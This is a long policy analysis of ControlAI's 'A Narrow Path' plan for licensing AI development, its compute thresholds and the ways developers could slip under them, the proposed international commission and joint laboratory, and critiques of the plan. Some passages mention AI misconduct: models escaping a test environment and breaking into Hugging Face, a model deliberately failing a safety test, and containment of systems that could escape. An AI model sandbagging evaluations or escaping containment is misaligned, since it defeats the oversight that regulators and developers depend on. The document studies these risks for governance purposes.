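The data centre first needs a compute licence, because its chips can perform 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, a hundred times the threshold. The regulator can refuse or revoke the operator's licence. The operator can also turn the company away if it can't establish the company's identity.

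The company then applies for a training licence. The regulator can refuse if the plans for managing risk are weak or the early safety case is unconvincing. This is the best time to refuse, since no model exists yet for anyone to steal or misuse.

Once training starts, the AI Safety Board can order a shutdown, but it needs a reason. In the US version, ControlAI expects the regulator to monitor development "proactively and iteratively" but doesn't name any measurements that the developer must report. A month of training also gives a government office little time to act. If an official requests a test in the second week and receives the results in the third, only a week of training is left.

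When training ends, the company tests the model. If the model can escape its environment or surpasses people at general tasks, it is illegal no matter which licences the company holds.

To release a legal model, the company needs an application licence. ControlAI proposes no separate licence for releasing a model, so the company's own chatbot would presumably count as the first application. The regulator can refuse the licence, and automatic approval shouldn't apply if the model is more capable than those already on sale. Other firms that build on the model then apply for their own application licences, which the regulator can also refuse. A Narrow Path is less clear about whether the company needs a licence to use the model internally before release, which could matter a great deal if its engineers are the first to benefit.

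### Penalties and shutdowns

Only the international version of the brief lists revoked licences, deleted systems and criminal charges as penalties. The US version and ControlAI's British one omit them, but both keep the Board's power to order shutdowns. A Narrow Path proposes harsher penalties. Its regulators could stop a training run or a whole project, revoke licences permanently, dismiss teams and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases they could dissolve a company and auction its assets. The auction would presumably have to exclude the model's weights, because selling them would transfer the dangerous system to a new owner.

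Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem. Developers run many copies of a model during training and repeatedly save its weights. The weights of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A regulator could supervise the deletion of every copy it knew about and still not know whether others remained.

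In a comment under the announcement by Miotti and colleagues, a LessWrong reader worried that a developer or cloud provider would hesitate to carry out a shutdown order because it would cost them money. The reader suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown switch and letting companies sue for damages if it acted needlessly, then realised that the plan's longer-term proposal for controls built into chips probably served the same purpose. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that such chips, which were still prototypes at the time, could check whether a training run is authorised and whether the developer's licence is still valid.

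None of the three briefs describes a way to appeal the regulator's decisions. That is a serious omission for a regulator that can close a company, and it makes the regulator's independence more important. For the United States, ControlAI proposes a commission whose members serve staggered terms, with no more than a bare majority from the same party. It suggests funding the agency through fees from the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration does. The FDA collects fees from a large industry, but an AI regulator might depend on a few very large companies for most of its budget.

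### The cap on general intelligence

ControlAI would limit general intelligence through its ban on AI that surpasses humans in general tasks and through its licensing rules. Those rules would apply to developers above the compute threshold and to those whose models exceed certain "general intelligence benchmarks".

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that, for such a benchmark, a regulator could give an AI system the same tasks as remote workers. If the system did better, the regulator would treat it as though it had crossed a compute threshold, even if its training had used much less computation. Remote workers are a sensible comparison because they do their jobs through a computer, so an AI can attempt the same work. Miotti prefers these tasks to exam-style tests because developers sometimes train their models on the exam questions, and ever harder exams mainly compare AIs with one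 another.

The regulator would still have to choose a pass mark. Suppose it collects 1,000 jobs, gives each one to both a remote worker and the AI, and asks judges to pick the better result without knowing who produced it. An AI that wins 60% of the comparisons might win nearly all the translations and lose every job that takes more than a week. Whether it has exceeded remote workers depends on which jobs the regulator included, which workers it hired and how much computing time it allowed the AI.

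Docker suggested collecting data from online job markets, where everyone would notice if AIs began to outcompete people. That would avoid an artificial test, but the system would already be on sale. Miotti wanted governments to start writing formal benchmarks and expected the early ones to be imperfect. (A true scale of intelligence would have to wait for the science in Phase 2.)

A bigger problem is that the test is triggered too late. A system that outperforms remote workers is already at about human level, where Miotti thinks the danger begins. It might also break the ban on surpassing humans in general tasks, so the same result could mean either that the developer needs a licence or that no licence could make the system legal. A lower threshold, such as matching remote workers on a quarter of the jobs, would give some warning, but ControlAI hasn't proposed one.

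The test also requires a finished model, so developers can't use it to find out before training whether they need permission. A company could train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without a licence and only then discover that it beats remote workers. The brief doesn't say whether the company would have broken the law or could apply for a licence afterwards. It also doesn't say who would test the many models below the compute threshold, whose developers would have good reason to want low scores.

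Apart Research, which organises AI safety research events, held a policy sprint in June 2025 where participants looked for faults in *A Narrow Path*. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research* page reproduces the summary of one entry, by Gideon Daniel Giftson T. He concluded that the plan's policies on AI capabilities were not technically sound and that some of its definitions were vague. The sprint's reviewer singled out his point about sandbagging. Giftson proposed oversight that begins when chips are manufactured, and a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up. He didn't think even these measures would guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

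### What the numbers catch

The two compute thresholds fit together fairly well. A data centre at the compute threshold would need about three years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP if its chips ran at full speed. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so at a more realistic half speed the run would take over six years. Few developers would wait that long, because their model would be obsolete before it was finished. Anyone who wants to train with more than 10²⁵ FLOP in a reasonable time therefore needs a data centre that the regulator already knows about.

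Smaller runs are another matter. DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or a third of ControlAI's threshold. Scher and colleagues give similar figures of about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. None of these would need a training licence. A hundred H100s at half speed could repeat the V3 run in about two years.

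The result depends on counting only the weights that the network uses for each token. If a regulator counted all 671 billion, V3 would come to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and need a licence. The smaller figure better measures the computation the chips did, but the law would have to specify which weights to count.

Other proposals draw the lines elsewhere:

| Proposal | Training | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Licence above 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 100 H100s |
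| Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP; ban above 10²⁴ | No more than 16 H100s or the equivalent outside monitored facilities |
| Keep the Future Human | Example limit of 10²⁷ FLOP | Example limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running AI |

The strictest training limit in the table is a thousandth of the loosest. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous system, and they chose a low limit because setting it too high could be disastrous. Their ban would stop anyone from training a new model on the scale of DeepSeek V3. Aguirre's example in Keep the Future Human would allow runs 100 times larger than the smallest that would need a licence under ControlAI's plan.

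*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny of models, such as reporting and evaluation. Such a trigger can be rough, because if it catches a harmless model by mistake, the developer only has to do some paperwork. ControlAI would use its threshold to determine who needs permission, so a mistake could block a useful project or let a dangerous one go ahead without any review.

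### Ways under the threshold

Better algorithms are the most serious threat to the thresholds, because they reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this amount has fallen by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Commenting on the announcement by Miotti and colleagues, one LessWrong reader called algorithmic progress the plan's primary weakness, because regulators can't easily block it by monitoring large data centres.

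At the slowest of those rates, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about two years, 4 × 10²² in five and 1.7 × 10²⁰ in ten. One H100 could perform that last amount in two days. At the fastest rate, the first tenfold reduction would take less than seven months. ControlAI wants its restrictions to last for 20 years, but nobody knows whether progress will continue at anything like these rates for even ten years.

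The AI Safety Board could keep lowering the threshold. If it divided the threshold by three each year, after one year the threshold would equal the compute used to train DeepSeek V3. Each cut would cover developers with less money and less conspicuous equipment, until the regulator was trying to license people with a few chips in an office.

The other remedy is to slow the research. Barnett argues that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research if they wanted to restrain progress for more than a few months, and Scher and colleagues include such restrictions in their agreement. ControlAI's ban on AIs improving AIs doesn't restrict human researchers, who made most of the past gains, so it wouldn't by itself slow progress below its historical rate. A training threshold that has to last 20 years probably needs limits on human research too, which would be much harder to reconcile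 with Miotti's promise to leave most of the field alone.

Models like o1 compute for longer while they answer. Docker asked whether this made the whole approach obsolete, and Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that it "challenges it, but it doesn't invalidate it". The compute licence helps somewhat. Barnett notes that if dangerous results take an enormous amount of this computation, only large clusters can supply it, and governments would already be monitoring those clusters under the regime he describes.

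But a small cluster can run many copies of a finished model. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per active weight, so DeepSeek V3 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token. Even at a tenth of their full speed, 100 H100s could produce 135,000 tokens a second, enough for 2,700 copies of V3 each generating 50 tokens a second. The limit on running AI in Keep the Future Human wouldn't prevent this either, since it is a thousand times higher than ControlAI's compute threshold. It is also unclear whether a company would need a new application licence to have a licensed model reason for ten times longer, because the company would have changed a setting and not the model.

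A developer could also avoid needing a licence by merging models. It could train four models with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and combine them, for instance by building a larger network in which each handles part of the work. No single run would need a licence, but together they would have used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would close this loophole by counting all the computation used to develop the final system.

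A Narrow Path focuses especially on distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. If training the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP and training the small one took 10²⁴, a regulator that looked only at the last run would count about 1% of the compute. The proposed rule would count both runs. As worded, though, it covers the compute that the developer itself uses, so it might miss a large model that another company trained and published. If a regulator counted that model as well, a student who fine-tuned a downloaded copy could need a training licence. ControlAI's application licence would suit the student better, but it applies only if the downloaded model has a licence.

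A developer could also cheat by spreading one large run over several small sites. Ten sites with 90 H100s each would all be below the compute threshold, and together they could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 260 days at half speed. Miotti replied that slow connections between sites make such runs inefficient and that governments could punish developers who tried them. If poor connections halved the speed again, the run would take about a year and a half, which is still faster than using one site alone.

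MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* offers a partial remedy for the group's own, stricter proposal. It adds a memory limit to the 16-H100 rule, so that any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must also register. Without the limit, a developer could choose slower chips with more memory and fit a much larger model at each site. The rule also treats chips in different places as one cluster if they work together or have a fast enough connection. ControlAI could borrow both ideas, because its compute threshold is based only on speed.

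### Who could get a licence?

Giftson also found the licensing framework inequitable. For training, the cost of computing would exclude most people before the regulator did. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 5.6 million H100 hours at half of peak speed. That would cost about $22 million at about $4 an hour, the rate implied by the protein-model experiments of Maiwald and colleagues. A company that can afford this can probably also afford to prepare a risk management plan.

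The compute licence could be more unfair. A university with 101 chips would have to meet the same requirements for tracking hardware and checking users as a cloud provider with 100,000. The application licence would also favour established firms, since only products that resemble licensed ones would get automatic approval.

*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* argues that safety rules protect established companies when they require the kind of safety staff and procedures those companies already have. It describes a framework proposed by Anthropic that also starts at 10²⁵ FLOP but spares small laboratories by applying only to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. Under that framework, courts could fine a company, pause its future releases or restrict models already in use, whereas ControlAI's regulator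 could prevent the training run.

A Narrow Path does not exempt small companies, and an exemption would be hard to add without weakening the plan, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. Lower fees, help with applications, and simpler duties for data centres only slightly above the threshold would make more sense.

### Layers of defence

Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that compute is "just one proxy" and that policy needs several layers of defence, so that the bans and the remote-worker test can catch systems the compute threshold misses. He would also cap the computing power of any one data centre. He gave no figure, saying only that the cap would be "pretty high".

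The ceiling is supposed to create what nuclear inspectors call a breakout time, the time a country would need to build a weapon after deciding to cheat. For example, a hypothetical data centre limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would need more than three years to complete an illegal run of 10²⁷ FLOP. An operator could shorten that by smuggling in more chips, but inspectors would have time to notice.

Several layers are better than one threshold, but enforcing the bans depends on the compute licences, which inspectors use to decide where to look. The ban on breakout applies to a model trained with 10²³ FLOP, for example, but the regulator would not learn of that model through licensing. If dangerous systems become small enough to train outside licensed facilities, the bans will still be law, but regulators will depend on intelligence work and whistleblowers to enforce them. In *LawAI’s comments on the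 Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and Bullock recommend protecting whistleblowers who reveal a risk to public safety even if nobody has broken a rule. ControlAI's brief does not include this protection.

How long the layers would work depends partly on how long governments can find the chips. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, examined that question in 2026 for a regime like the one Scher and colleagues propose. Governments are in a fairly good position now, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and most of the computing power is in relatively few large data centres. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, smugglers are hiding others, and both leading companies and small groups keep publishing better methods for distributed training.

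Barnett thinks governments could reverse some of these losses. They could repair a monitoring system that someone had learned to cheat and, with difficulty, regain control of scattered chips. But algorithmic progress and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to undo. A model can need 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run, so once it exists, governments would have to monitor far smaller clusters.

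Barnett's paper analyses what could go wrong, but it doesn't establish that governments have already lost control or when they would. He says that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and that governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it. He therefore recommends starting with cheap measures that keep control possible: finding existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

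ControlAI's compute licence would do part of this by requiring operators to track their hardware and know their customers. Those records would remain useful even if better algorithms made the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold obsolete, because a government that later wanted a lower limit would know where many of the chips were. But the records would cover only the countries that adopted the licence. A Hoover Institution paper argues that no single jurisdiction can constrain what frontier AI can do, because dozens of countries are developing it, researchers publish their methods and anyone can buy computing power.

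## Who could build above the limit, and what would hold countries to it?

Phase 1 of A Narrow Path would extend the rules beyond the countries that first adopt them. An International AI Safety Commission would check that governments enforce the limits. Only researchers at GUARD, a joint laboratory, could go beyond what private companies may do. Miotti and colleagues want institutions that keep the controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry or "rogue development".

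The first condition is non-proliferation, which means keeping the most dangerous systems in as few hands as possible. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Miotti also called for an international body to oversee AI, a way to verify that countries comply, and benefits for those that join.

### Non-proliferation and open weights

Miotti takes the idea from arms control. Each additional country or company with a dangerous system might misuse it or have an accident, and gives inspectors one more place to watch. Miotti describes the risk as multiplying with the number of holders, which is roughly right while the total risk is small. If each holder independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 5% with five holders and 63% with 100.

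At some point this policy would stop developers from publishing the weights of their most capable models. Miotti thinks publication is untenable above a certain level of danger, because terrorists and hostile states could download the model too. He didn't say where that level lies. The ban would have to cover every country with a capable developer, because once one company publishes a model, anyone in the world can copy it.

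### An inspectorate for AI

The Commission would do for AI roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. It would track stocks of computing power, check that each country has a licensing system and enforces the safety conditions, and help countries monitor one another.

Miotti thinks the nuclear model fits because both technologies have civilian and military uses and both depend on a physical input that is hard to hide, which for AI is chips. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), he points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. He adds that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Such images don't show what a data centre's chips are computing,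 so inspectors would still need to go inside or rely on monitoring built into the chips.

Docker asked how the United States and China would agree to this, given how weakly international law is enforced. Miotti replied that the IAEA works fairly well, that countries have largely given up biological weapons, and that rivals have banned human cloning. He argued that without cooperation, one country would eventually have to force the others to stop, and that forcing a nuclear power would risk nuclear war.

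These precedents are weaker than they look. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret bioweapons programme for years after signing it. The superpowers also still had nuclear weapons when they agreed to give up biological ones, whereas a government that gives up superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China never made that promise. They choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors and keep their weapons sites closed. The Commission would have to inspect the most advanced projects in those two countries, which the IAEA has never done. India, Pakistan and North Korea have also built nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. The world has survived those failures, but Miotti believes a single superintelligence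 could cause extinction.

Scher and colleagues deal with the superpowers more directly by having the United States and China lead their coalition. Verification would be central because the members don't trust each other. Miotti's 2026 article is closer to this than the nuclear comparison suggests. In his plan, each member would prevent superintelligence at home, and the group would use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against outsiders. The group could start without every country as long as it controlled the chip supply. The article doesn't mention GUARD, so it is unclear how important the laboratory still is to him.

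### What would count as "proven safe"?

GUARD follows earlier proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member countries fund together. It would take on some of the riskiest and potentially most useful AI research, with security as tight as a national defence project's. Miotti sees it partly as a way to ease competition between governments, because one that expects a share of the results has less reason to race ahead alone and perhaps build superintelligence by accident. GUARD's goal would be transformative AI, so the ban on superintelligence presumably applies there too.

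Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, studied CERN's history and concluded that a CERN for AI probably wouldn't work, because CERN grew out of unusual historical conditions and particle physics differs from AI research. He prefers a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which would bring experts together at fixed intervals to agree on what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. Such a body would be cheaper and would suit a field whose researchers are spread around the world. But it would only assess research, so governments that wanted more powerful systems would still have to build their own.

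Under Miotti's rule, signatory countries receive the benefits of GUARD's work once it has been "proven safe". When he described the rule, he didn't give a standard of proof or say who would certify it. He added "safe by design", which suggests evidence about how a system is built, as with his cancer classifier. That standard would be hard for a general system to meet, since present methods can't rule out a dangerous ability. If GUARD applied the rule strictly, it could release narrow tools but perhaps no general ones until the science planned for Phase 2 exists. Under a looser reading, GUARD could submit the same kind of safety case as a company.

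The timing of the proof is a bigger problem. ControlAI's 2025 brief bars anyone from developing an AI without a safety case. GUARD's proof comes only at release, after the system has already been running in the laboratory. If the system can escape, it is dangerous before anyone decides whether to share it. Until release, members would be relying on a control argument, that GUARD's security can contain the system.

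This makes some sense. Biologists handle the most dangerous pathogens only in laboratories with the strictest containment, without having to prove them harmless first. But a pathogen doesn't look for flaws in the building, and Miotti himself says AI agents are more like adversaries than weapons. OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment in July 2026, and GUARD would work with stronger models.

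Miotti also didn't say whether GUARD could use AIs to improve other AIs. If so, the laboratory would run the feedback loop that the rest of the plan tries to prevent. Otherwise, its researchers would have to do by hand much of the work that companies now use models to do.

GUARD shouldn't certify its own systems, because its staff and funders would want to see them used. The Centre for International Governance Innovation's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would allow only a joint laboratory to develop very high-risk AI and would give standards and monitoring to a separate agency. The Commission could set standards for GUARD and monitor it. But it would struggle to find qualified reviewers if most experts worked at GUARD, and its members would be the same governments waiting for GUARD's results. Each country's regulator could provide an independent check by reviewing GUARD's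 systems as it would a company's, with the power to refuse to admit them.

Raising money commercially could make the conflict worse. Replying to the announcement, a LessWrong reader suggested that GUARD could sell shares and subscriptions, which might win over the industry and make the laboratory more productive. But GUARD would then have investors who profit from early release, and Miotti blames that kind of commercial pressure for unsafe decisions at AI companies.

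### Would members get the benefits?

Docker asked Miotti to imagine a government such as Nigeria's deciding whether to join. It might expect faster growth outside the agreement, and GUARD's results are supposed to persuade it to join anyway. But fundamental advances in AI are usually dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. Nigeria could accept limits on its own AI development and then learn that GUARD considers the most valuable results too dangerous to share.

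Miotti accepted most of this. He expects controllable transformative AI to look in many ways like AlphaFold. A more powerful AlphaFold covering most of chemistry and biology would not be an adversary, but in the wrong hands it could help create a pathogen that kills millions. GUARD would therefore release only research that is proven safe, or send it through restricted channels, for example only to participating countries' governments.

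His answer shows that "safe" in the release rule can mean either that a model won't escape or act on its own, or that people can't misuse it. The chemistry model is safe only in the first sense, so whether GUARD could release it depends on which meaning applies. The restricted channel is a compromise, but it conflicts with non-proliferation, because Miotti's own reasoning implies that each government given the model would add to the risk. If GUARD gave it to only five of 100 governments, the other 95 would have the complaint that Docker predicted.

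GUARD could avoid some of this by sharing what its systems produce but not the systems themselves. Nigeria might get a malaria drug and the data to manufacture it without getting the model that designed it. This would benefit the country, but it would still depend on GUARD for whatever it needed next.

Nigeria would also have a recent reason for doubt. Miotti recounts in a 2026 article that the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both. A government that restricts commercial models this way might not readily share what a secret laboratory produces. The agreement would need to state in advance what members receive and let them appeal if GUARD withholds it.

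### Would the rules work in China?

Another entrant in Apart Research's 2025 policy sprint tested the plan against China's political system. ControlAI co-hosted the sprint, and two of the plan's co-authors, Bilge and Kasten, commented on a draft of the study. The study is mainly about Phase 0, but it also covers what could go wrong after China signs a treaty. It identifies four risky assumptions in the plan: that regulators will be independent, that local governments will comply, that companies will police themselves, and that a country's incentives will stay the same.

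A Narrow Path calls for regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". In China, central government, local government and business can all put pressure on a regulator. The study cites an attempt to regulate the power sector independently in the early 2000s and the cancelled 2020 stock-market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, as signs that agencies that are independent on paper may not always be so in practice. It also cites a 2025 report that found that China enforces its AI rules in campaigns and that enforcement remains "selective and uneven". The study warns that failure could be gradual, with a regulator overlooking an under-reported training run, then a test that a model failed on purpose, and eventually a laboratory close to superintelligence.

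The proposed remedy is to ask for competence, transparency and outside checks instead of independence. The model is China's civil nuclear industry. Its two nuclear authorities sit within ministries led by the Communist Party, but they work alongside IAEA inspectors, and by most accounts the arrangement is a success. It is a good precedent for commercial data centres but a weaker one for a military AI project, because China doesn't open its nuclear weapons sites to the IAEA.

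Local officials are a separate difficulty, because Beijing rewards them for growth and investment. During the 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, the governments of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, disabled monitors and delayed enforcement to protect local industry. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. AI companies could get similar protection. The speech-recognition company iFlytek already has strong backing in Anhui province, as do cloud data centres in Guizhou.

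To address this, the study suggests international training and equipment programmes, which would help local officials and let outsiders see what they are doing. It also suggests more central control. Researchers have linked greater involvement by Party members to more transparent food-safety regulation and more credible corporate governance in China. The author is unsure about applying this to AI, since it runs against the principle of independent regulation.

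The third assumption concerns review boards and compliance staff inside companies. The study's example is Pinduoduo, a Chinese retailer whose apps exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. Its internal oversight bodies lacked the independence and technical skill to prevent this. An AI company with equally weak oversight could buy chips on the grey market or split a training run to stay below the threshold. The study recommends saving copies of the weights during training, checking training logs cryptographically and building security into chips. But Chinese data centres and chipmakers would have to carry out these measures, so the study also considers using the Party committees already inside technology firms.

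The study's author expects the last assumption to cause the most trouble. China still needs foreign chips, so it has reason to respect a treaty that preserves its access to them. Once it can make enough advanced chips itself, it will lose much less by leaving. The United States may likewise see little reason to sign while it is ahead. A Narrow Path addresses defection by states only in Phase 1, but the study's author wants incentives from the beginning. Defectors could face sanctions, and members could receive access to chips with built-in controls, senior roles at GUARD, exclusive use of tested models, and an early promise to share the profits from any safe and very powerful AI.

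Most of the study's cases are failures chosen to illustrate a risk, so they can't show how often Chinese regulation fails. Western regulators have had similar failures. The US aviation regulator let Boeing's staff do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed. According to the study, the United States and its leading AI companies may currently be a bigger obstacle to an agreement than China.

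The cases suggest that Chinese enforcement improves when the leadership in Beijing wants it to. That helps with the first three problems but makes the fourth more serious. Party committees could make a company obey the treaty this year and, if the leadership changed its mind, help it hide a project next year. The Commission would therefore need evidence that doesn't pass through Chinese officials and, for the same reason, evidence that doesn't pass through American ones.

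### Is this kind of control authoritarian?

Besides making the comparison with private nuclear weapons, Miotti answered the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that a lack of control now would lead to more surveillance later. If every house contained something as dangerous as a nuclear bomb, people could survive only by letting the state watch every house. He would rather control a few large sites while dangerous AI still depends on them, and leave everyone else their privacy.

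The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict the opposite, arguing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that non-proliferation itself leads to growing state control. Nuclear rules were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but the main techniques of AI are widely known, and public models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. A government serious about non-proliferation would have to restrict open weights, then paid access to capable models, and might end up deciding what researchers can publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of the policy to say at what point they would stop adding restrictions.

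They also recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI could give many people the means to cause mass deaths, but thinks strict non-proliferation would be ineffective and "freedom-damaging".

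Both predictions assume that dangerous AI will take fewer resources to build. Miotti's argument is strongest if a few large sites remain necessary for a long time, but he conceded in his 2026 article that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor. If that happens, the Commission would have to watch small sites as well, and the plan would bring some of the surveillance he hoped to avoid. He could reply, as he told Docker, that this is still better than extinction.

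That reply persuades only people who already think extinction is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Comparing superintelligence to a nuclear bomb in a backyard does not settle the disagreement among informed people about superintelligence, because nobody seriously doubts what the bomb would do.

### What if AI is a normal technology?

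In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that drastic measures against superintelligence do harm if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. They compare AI to electricity, which factories took decades to use well because they had to reorganise around it. They call a takeover by misaligned AI a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could help to find out. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

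Non-proliferation has drawbacks even if the risk isn't real. Fewer companies would compete, and only their researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. Many products would also depend on the same few models, so attackers could exploit one flaw in all of them, as they did in the 2000s with worms that targeted Microsoft Windows. GUARD would make this worse if its members all adopted one laboratory's system.

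Narayanan and Kapoor prefer what they call resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents from any source. Their examples include paying people to report software flaws, screening orders for synthetic biological material and protecting whistleblowers. These measures would be useful whether or not superintelligence is possible, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that others would not be. Publishing more open models, for example, might spread power and help defenders, but it could also release a superintelligence that nobody can control. They see no compromise that would work well both if superintelligence is possible and if it isn't.

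The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the comparison with electricity. It argues that the boldest users, more than cautious institutions, determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without their hospitals arranging it, and another in which use by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures include anyone who uses AI at all, even a doctor who checks one treatment plan a month and so hands over little control.

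Its better argument is that AI companies can use a new model for research as soon as it works. The AI Futures Project expects this to produce a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. If so, slow adoption of AI by hospitals and courts would offer little protection, because the decisive events would take place inside a few laboratories.

The incidents of July 2026 also count against one of Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions. The two argued that an AI would have to prove itself in less critical settings before anyone gave it consequential powers, and that a system that took commands too literally would fail in those settings. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had decided what to trust them with. But the incident did not become a catastrophe, and a supporter of resilience would say the right response is for companies to improve their defenses.

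They now give more weight to rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They take self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' view that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers, but it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that its models have quickly become good at open-ended technical work.

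Their views on policy have changed less. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available and want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, with alignment as one part. They criticise opponents of the AI industry who rely mainly on slowing progress, but also say slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". ControlAI could agree with that, but the two sides would still disagree about how to use the time, since Miotti defines superintelligence as something able to overpower a country's security forces, and no amount of software patching or DNA screening would stop that.

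## What science must exist before stronger systems are permitted?

Phase 2 of A Narrow Path has four scientific aims. Researchers would develop a way to measure intelligence and a theory for predicting a system's intelligence before training it. They would also need a precise language for stating what an AI must and must not do, and engineering methods that guarantee it complies. Miotti and colleagues call this last aim "safe-by-design AI engineering". Stronger systems would become acceptable once engineers could calculate the limits of a design before building it, as they do for bridges.

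According to the introduction to *A Narrow Path*, reproduced in an EA Forum linkpost, this science was far off in 2024 because nobody could predict an advanced AI's intelligence before developing it, and methods for measuring its competence afterwards were "incredibly limited".

### A scale for intelligence

Miotti defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals and thinks people can learn to measure it like any other physical phenomenon. He told the Future of Life Institute that so far we have only intuitions, such as that a rock has roughly no intelligence, a flower has a little and a mouse has more. Nobody can say whether an AI system is at the level of a cat, a dog or a person. The measurement of temperature also began with intuition. People put one hand in cold water and the other in hot, wrote down the difference they felt, and worked from there towards proper instruments.

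The history of temperature measurement suggests that this can succeed but can take much longer than 20 years. The first simple thermometers appeared around 1600. Readings from different thermometers could agree only after makers adopted fixed points, such as melting ice and boiling water. It took until 1848 for the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, to propose a scale that didn't depend on how mercury or any other substance behaves.

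Intelligence may also be harder to measure. Psychologists have tested it in people for more than a century, and their tests have become more reliable, but they still disagree about what the tests measure. An IQ score only ranks a person against other people. A score of 130 is higher than about 98% of the population's, but a regulator can't learn from it what the person can do, and has no obvious way to use that ranking to score a machine.

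*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) avoids this problem by rating tasks instead of ranking test-takers. It uses 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, understanding other minds or knowledge of natural science. According to *Scales++* (2025), which builds on the method, the language model GPT-4o rates each question from 0 to 5 on each demand. A system's score for each demand then reflects how difficult a task it can handle. People and AI systems could in principle share such a scale, because neither a question's rating nor a system's score depends on who else took the test. The ratings also help predict whether a system will answer a new question correctly, even one from an unfamiliar benchmark.

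This is close to what Miotti wants, but the method produces a profile of abilities, so a regulator would have to set a limit across many dimensions at once. The method also requires a finished model to test. And because the measuring instrument includes a language model, GPT-4o, errors in that model's judgement become errors in the scale.

METR's time horizon is a single number in a familiar unit. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates it. Each model attempts a set of mostly software tasks, about eight times per task, and METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

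The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*. In the notation of METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it is

*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β),

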